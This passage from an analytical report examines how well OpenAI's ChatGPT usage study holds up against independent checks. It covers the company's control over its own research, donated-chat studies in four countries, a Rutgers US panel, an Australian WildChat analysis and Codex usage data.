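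Changes over time are less vulnerable to classifier error, because a classifier with a steady bias can still detect a shift. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work messages in the year to early 2026, while working with computers, the category that includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. Some of that fall may be due to programmers moving to Codex, which the data exclude. Work use has also become more varied. Across 74 countries, the ten most common activities made up an average of 56.0% of work messages in the first quarter of 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

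## How well company data stand up to outside checks

Most of these figures come from messages that only OpenAI can analyse, so outsiders cannot re-run the analysis. OpenAI also chose what to study and publish. The study covers only consumer chat, which is one part of what people do with AI.

### OpenAI's control over the research

Tom Cunningham, the study's second author, left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the paper appeared. In December, WIRED reported that he had grown frustrated with limits on what the economic research team could publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises WIRED's account, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had left. Some of WIRED's anonymous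 sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team also studied where disruption might arise. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world, it was expected to "take agency for the outcomes". Kwon may have meant that researchers should offer solutions along with problems, but staff could also have taken his words as a reason to withhold bad news.

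These complaints are about the team's research in general and do not show an error in "How People Use ChatGPT". Tom Cunningham now works at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and his staff page there lists the ChatGPT research among his past work.

The complaints matter more for what a company leaves out, since it can publish only accurate figures and still avoid awkward subjects. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of WildChat, points out that recent company reports on usage never mention erotic or pornographic conversations, although journalists and academics have documented many. None of the 24 topic labels in "How People Use ChatGPT" is for sexual content. Such messages were probably classified as fiction or role-play, and nobody can work out from the published totals how many there were.

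Zoë Hitzig, another co-author, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds that she feared OpenAI would exploit what users had confided about their health, relationships and beliefs. Neither article reports her criticising the study, so her departure is not evidence against it. Advertising gives OpenAI a new commercial interest in how it describes its audience, which is a reason to treat its later releases with more care.

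The study had several safeguards, though some have little to do with accuracy. Harvard's ethics approval mainly protects users. Deming, the outside co-author, had his own reputation at stake, but he could not read the messages either, and he has since worked with OpenAI on Signals. Outsiders can request the code and check it for mistakes in the method, but they cannot use it to find wrong labels on messages that nobody is allowed to read. The published prompts are more useful because anyone can apply them to other chats, and outsiders can follow the trends through the monthly Signals totals.

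OpenAI's later work is less independent of the company. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on OpenAI's Codex tool, discloses that its two co-authors from Columbia and Wharton were paid contractors for OpenAI. It also thanks Friedlander, the spokesperson, for editorial feedback, which may have been only about the prose.

### Donated chats from four countries

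Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on company usage data: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which has pooled 24,521 conversations from seven older datasets. The conversations involve 52 models, so they are of limited use for checking percentages about ChatGPT.

Publishing only totals also limits what other researchers can do. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares ten measures of how much different occupations use AI, but leaves out ChatGPT because the public data cover only broad occupational groups. Anthropic has tried a compromise in which outside partners chose the questions and designed the studies, while the company handled the data and released only group totals. Outsiders still have to trust how the company processes the data.

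Researchers can also ask users for their chats, since ChatGPT lets people download their whole history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose paper has the same main title as OpenAI's, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited donors through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. A script on each donor's device removed names and contact details before upload. The conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026.

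The researchers classified conversations by topic and intent using OpenAI's published prompts, with some changes. To classify them by purpose, they used an Anthropic prompt that separates work, coursework and personal use. Personal use ranged from 55% of conversations in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil. Across the four countries, work made up 20.8% of conversations and coursework 19.6%.

About 79% of the donated conversations were not for work, compared with 73% of messages in OpenAI's data for June 2025. The purpose classifier agreed well with a human reader (a kappa of 0.82 on 194 conversations), so this is good support for the finding that most consumer use is not work. About a quarter of these donors' non-work conversations were for study, a share that can't be calculated from OpenAI's yes-or-no label for work.

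The donated chats give less support to OpenAI's finding that work's share of use fell steeply. In India, Nigeria and Pakistan, that share hardly changed after mid-2024. In Brazil, it fell from nearly half in early 2023 to about a fifth. The worldwide fall may have come mostly from other countries, or the donors may differ from the people whose habits changed.

The topic shares in the donated conversations are close to OpenAI's. Practical Guidance made up 28.8% of the conversations and Seeking Information 22.0%, compared with 28.3% and 21.3% of messages in the OpenAI study. Writing's share was lower, at 21.5% compared with 28.1%, but the donations include later months, and Writing was losing share in OpenAI's data too. The samples differ in country, age and period, and one counts conversations while the other counts messages, so some of this agreement must be coincidence.

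#### What the fixed list of topics hid

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also sorted the conversations without a preset list of topics. They used a model to convert each conversation into numbers representing its meaning, grouped conversations with similar numbers, and then named the groups. They found between 36 and 53 topics per country.

Health and wellness was the largest topic in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). In Pakistan, the largest was translation between Urdu and English (7.2%). Current affairs came second in Nigeria, and questions about religion were common only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Earning money online was a leading topic in India and Pakistan, as was self-reflection in Brazil.

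OpenAI's list has labels for health and translation, but in the headline figures health is counted under Practical Guidance and translation under Writing. The list has no label for religion, current affairs or earning money online, so the study could not have found that these uses were common, even with a perfectly accurate classifier.

#### Why the rise in Expressing is an upper bound

In the donated chats, Expressing grew from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth in every country. To check whether individuals had changed how they used ChatGPT or the mix of users had changed, the researchers compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three. Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points as a share of these users' conversations, while Asking fell by 10.6 and Doing by 3.0.

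The true rise in Expressing was probably smaller. One of the authors labelled a sample of conversations by hand and agreed with only 35% of the classifier's Expressing labels. The classifier gave that label to 78% of the conversations the author considered Expressing.

Suppose the classifier labels 20 of every 100 recent conversations as Expressing. At that precision, seven of those labels are right. The classifier also misses some Expressing conversations, so the true number is about nine (7/0.78). If it labelled four in 100 at the start, the measured rise is 16 points, but the true rise is at most nine, assuming the error rates in the hand-labelled sample also apply to recent months.

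Many of the errors were questions or tasks that included personal details. One donor, for example, listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine did. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's definition makes overlap between the categories more likely, because it defines Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections rather than as whatever is left after Asking and Doing. One of the two researchers read 400 conversations labeled Expressing and found that nearly all contained a request, so OpenAI's definition would put most of those conversations under Asking or Doing.

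The donated chats are therefore weaker evidence that people increasingly talk to ChatGPT for company than that they tell it more about themselves when they want help. The fall in Asking may come from the same errors, so it does not contradict OpenAI's finding that Asking grew. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a similar trend towards social conversation in Karnam and colleagues' *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which used histories that people exported under European data-protection law.

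The sample is far from typical. Two thirds of the donors were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Many were students and relatively few had salaried office jobs, which probably lowers the share of work use and makes interest in earning money online look higher than it is. People with embarrassing histories may have refused to take part. Comparing users with themselves avoids some of these problems, but the result still covers only people willing to sell their chats to researchers. The labels also came from an OpenAI model, so the check is not fully independent of the company.

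### American and Australian conversations

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers many more people, all in the United States. An opt-in panel of 73,852 people shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, and the published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults. The period begins just after OpenAI's sample ends. A language model chose the main subject of each conversation from a list of 28.

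The closest match with OpenAI's study is in how educational use follows the school year. In the Rutgers panel, questions about schoolwork rise in late August, dip at Thanksgiving, halve over the winter break and decline in summer.

The work figures are harder to compare because they define work differently. Work is the main subject of only about one conversation in nine, even at its mid-morning peak, but a programmer's question about code might come under another subject. OpenAI's classifier would count that question as work if it seemed to be for a job.

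The share of conversations about health depends on how researchers count them. Health is the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, more than any other subject, but 22% involve health in some way if emotional support is included. Emotional support makes up a fifth of that larger group, or about 4.4% of all conversations. The closest category in OpenAI's study, relationships and personal reflection, accounted for 1.9% of messages. The categories and units differ, so 4.4% is not a correction of 1.9%, but it suggests that people seek emotional support more often than OpenAI's figure indicates.

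The panel also casts doubt on OpenAI's attempt to infer satisfaction from users' next messages. Only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers, and users asked for evidence in 0.22% of them. If people react as rarely on other subjects, their replies reveal little about whether the answers were good. A large share of Asking messages also doesn't mean that people check the answers before acting on them.

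People who join a panel and agree to share their chats may care less about privacy than other users, or have less to hide. A large sample does not remove that bias. If people avoid the panel because they discuss sensitive subjects with ChatGPT, the true share of emotional conversations could be even higher than the panel's figure.

In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied the study's categories to 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat from April 2023 to July 2025. They found that most were for work, nearly the opposite of the OpenAI study's result. Most were also Doing, compared with only 40% of messages in OpenAI's whole sample.

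Part of the explanation is who uses WildChat. The service offers free access to a chatbot in return for permission to collect the conversations, which probably attracts people with a task to finish and deters those with something private to discuss. The public version of the dataset also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

Ma and colleagues also define work differently from OpenAI. They include academic, technical and "productivity-oriented" activity, while OpenAI's prompt refers to work or employment. The Australian results are therefore weak evidence against OpenAI's work share. Self-expression did grow over time in both studies.

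### AI use outside consumer chat

Even an accurate analysis of consumer chats would miss what people do with other products, such as Codex. Codex is "agentic", meaning it can carry out a task by reading files, running commands and editing documents, whereas a chatbot mostly answers in text. The distinction is not sharp, because ChatGPT can also use some tools.

Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June, about 20% of them knowledge workers other than developers.

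Johnston and colleagues measured how many people used Codex and how many tokens it produced. Tokens are the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. The table gives their figures for June 2026.

| Account type | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% |
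| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Fewer than one in 100 individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced about a sixth of the text, measured in tokens, that individual users received from ChatGPT and Codex. That share exaggerates the amount of work, because Codex can write a great deal of text for a single request. It still shows that researchers can easily miss the heaviest use when they count users or messages.

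The most common Codex tasks in every group involved software, including writing, understanding and testing code. So a programmer who switches from pasting code into ChatGPT to using Codex lowers programming's small share of ChatGPT messages, even if they do more coding with AI than before.

Codex can explain little of the fall in Technical Help that the study found, because OpenAI released it only in April 2025, at first in a limited form. Rival coding tools may have drawn programmers away earlier, but the Codex data cannot show that. Leaving out Codex matters more for the Signals figures from 2026.

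The balance between Asking and Doing also depends on the tool. Johnston and colleagues contrast ChatGPT, where Asking makes up a large share of use, with Codex, which people mostly use to get work done. Codex tasks are also getting longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the figure was 25.6%. One such request may involve more work than a hundred chat messages, so a share of messages is a poor guide to how much work people do with AI.

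A language model estimated these durations from 0.1% of individual accounts that allow OpenAI to train on their data. Like the original study, the Codex paper uses records that only OpenAI holds. OpenAI's own staff have unlimited use and unusual expertise, so the paper's figures for them are weak evidence about other workplaces today.

The study does not cover Codex, business accounts, or people who use AI only through a search engine, WhatsApp or a rival chatbot such as Google's Gemini.

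### Which results the checks can test

| Check | Supports | Weakens | Cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Most use is not for work; guidance and information are leading topics | The idea that work's share fell everywhere after mid-2024 | Use in richer countries |
| Rutgers University | Tutoring follows the school year | Satisfaction scores; the 1.9% as a measure of emotional use | Trends before July 2025; use outside the US |
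| Ma and colleagues | Expressing grew | Little, given WildChat's users and the broad definition of work | Shares among typical ChatGPT users |
| Johnston and colleagues | None of the chat percentages directly | Coding's small share and Asking's lead, if taken to describe all AI use | Whether OpenAI labelled the chats correctly |

The survey by Bick and colleagues offers only a partial check on the study's comparisons between occupations. None of these checks can test the study's figures for adoption in richer and poorer countries. Testing those would require separate counts of ChatGPT users in each country.
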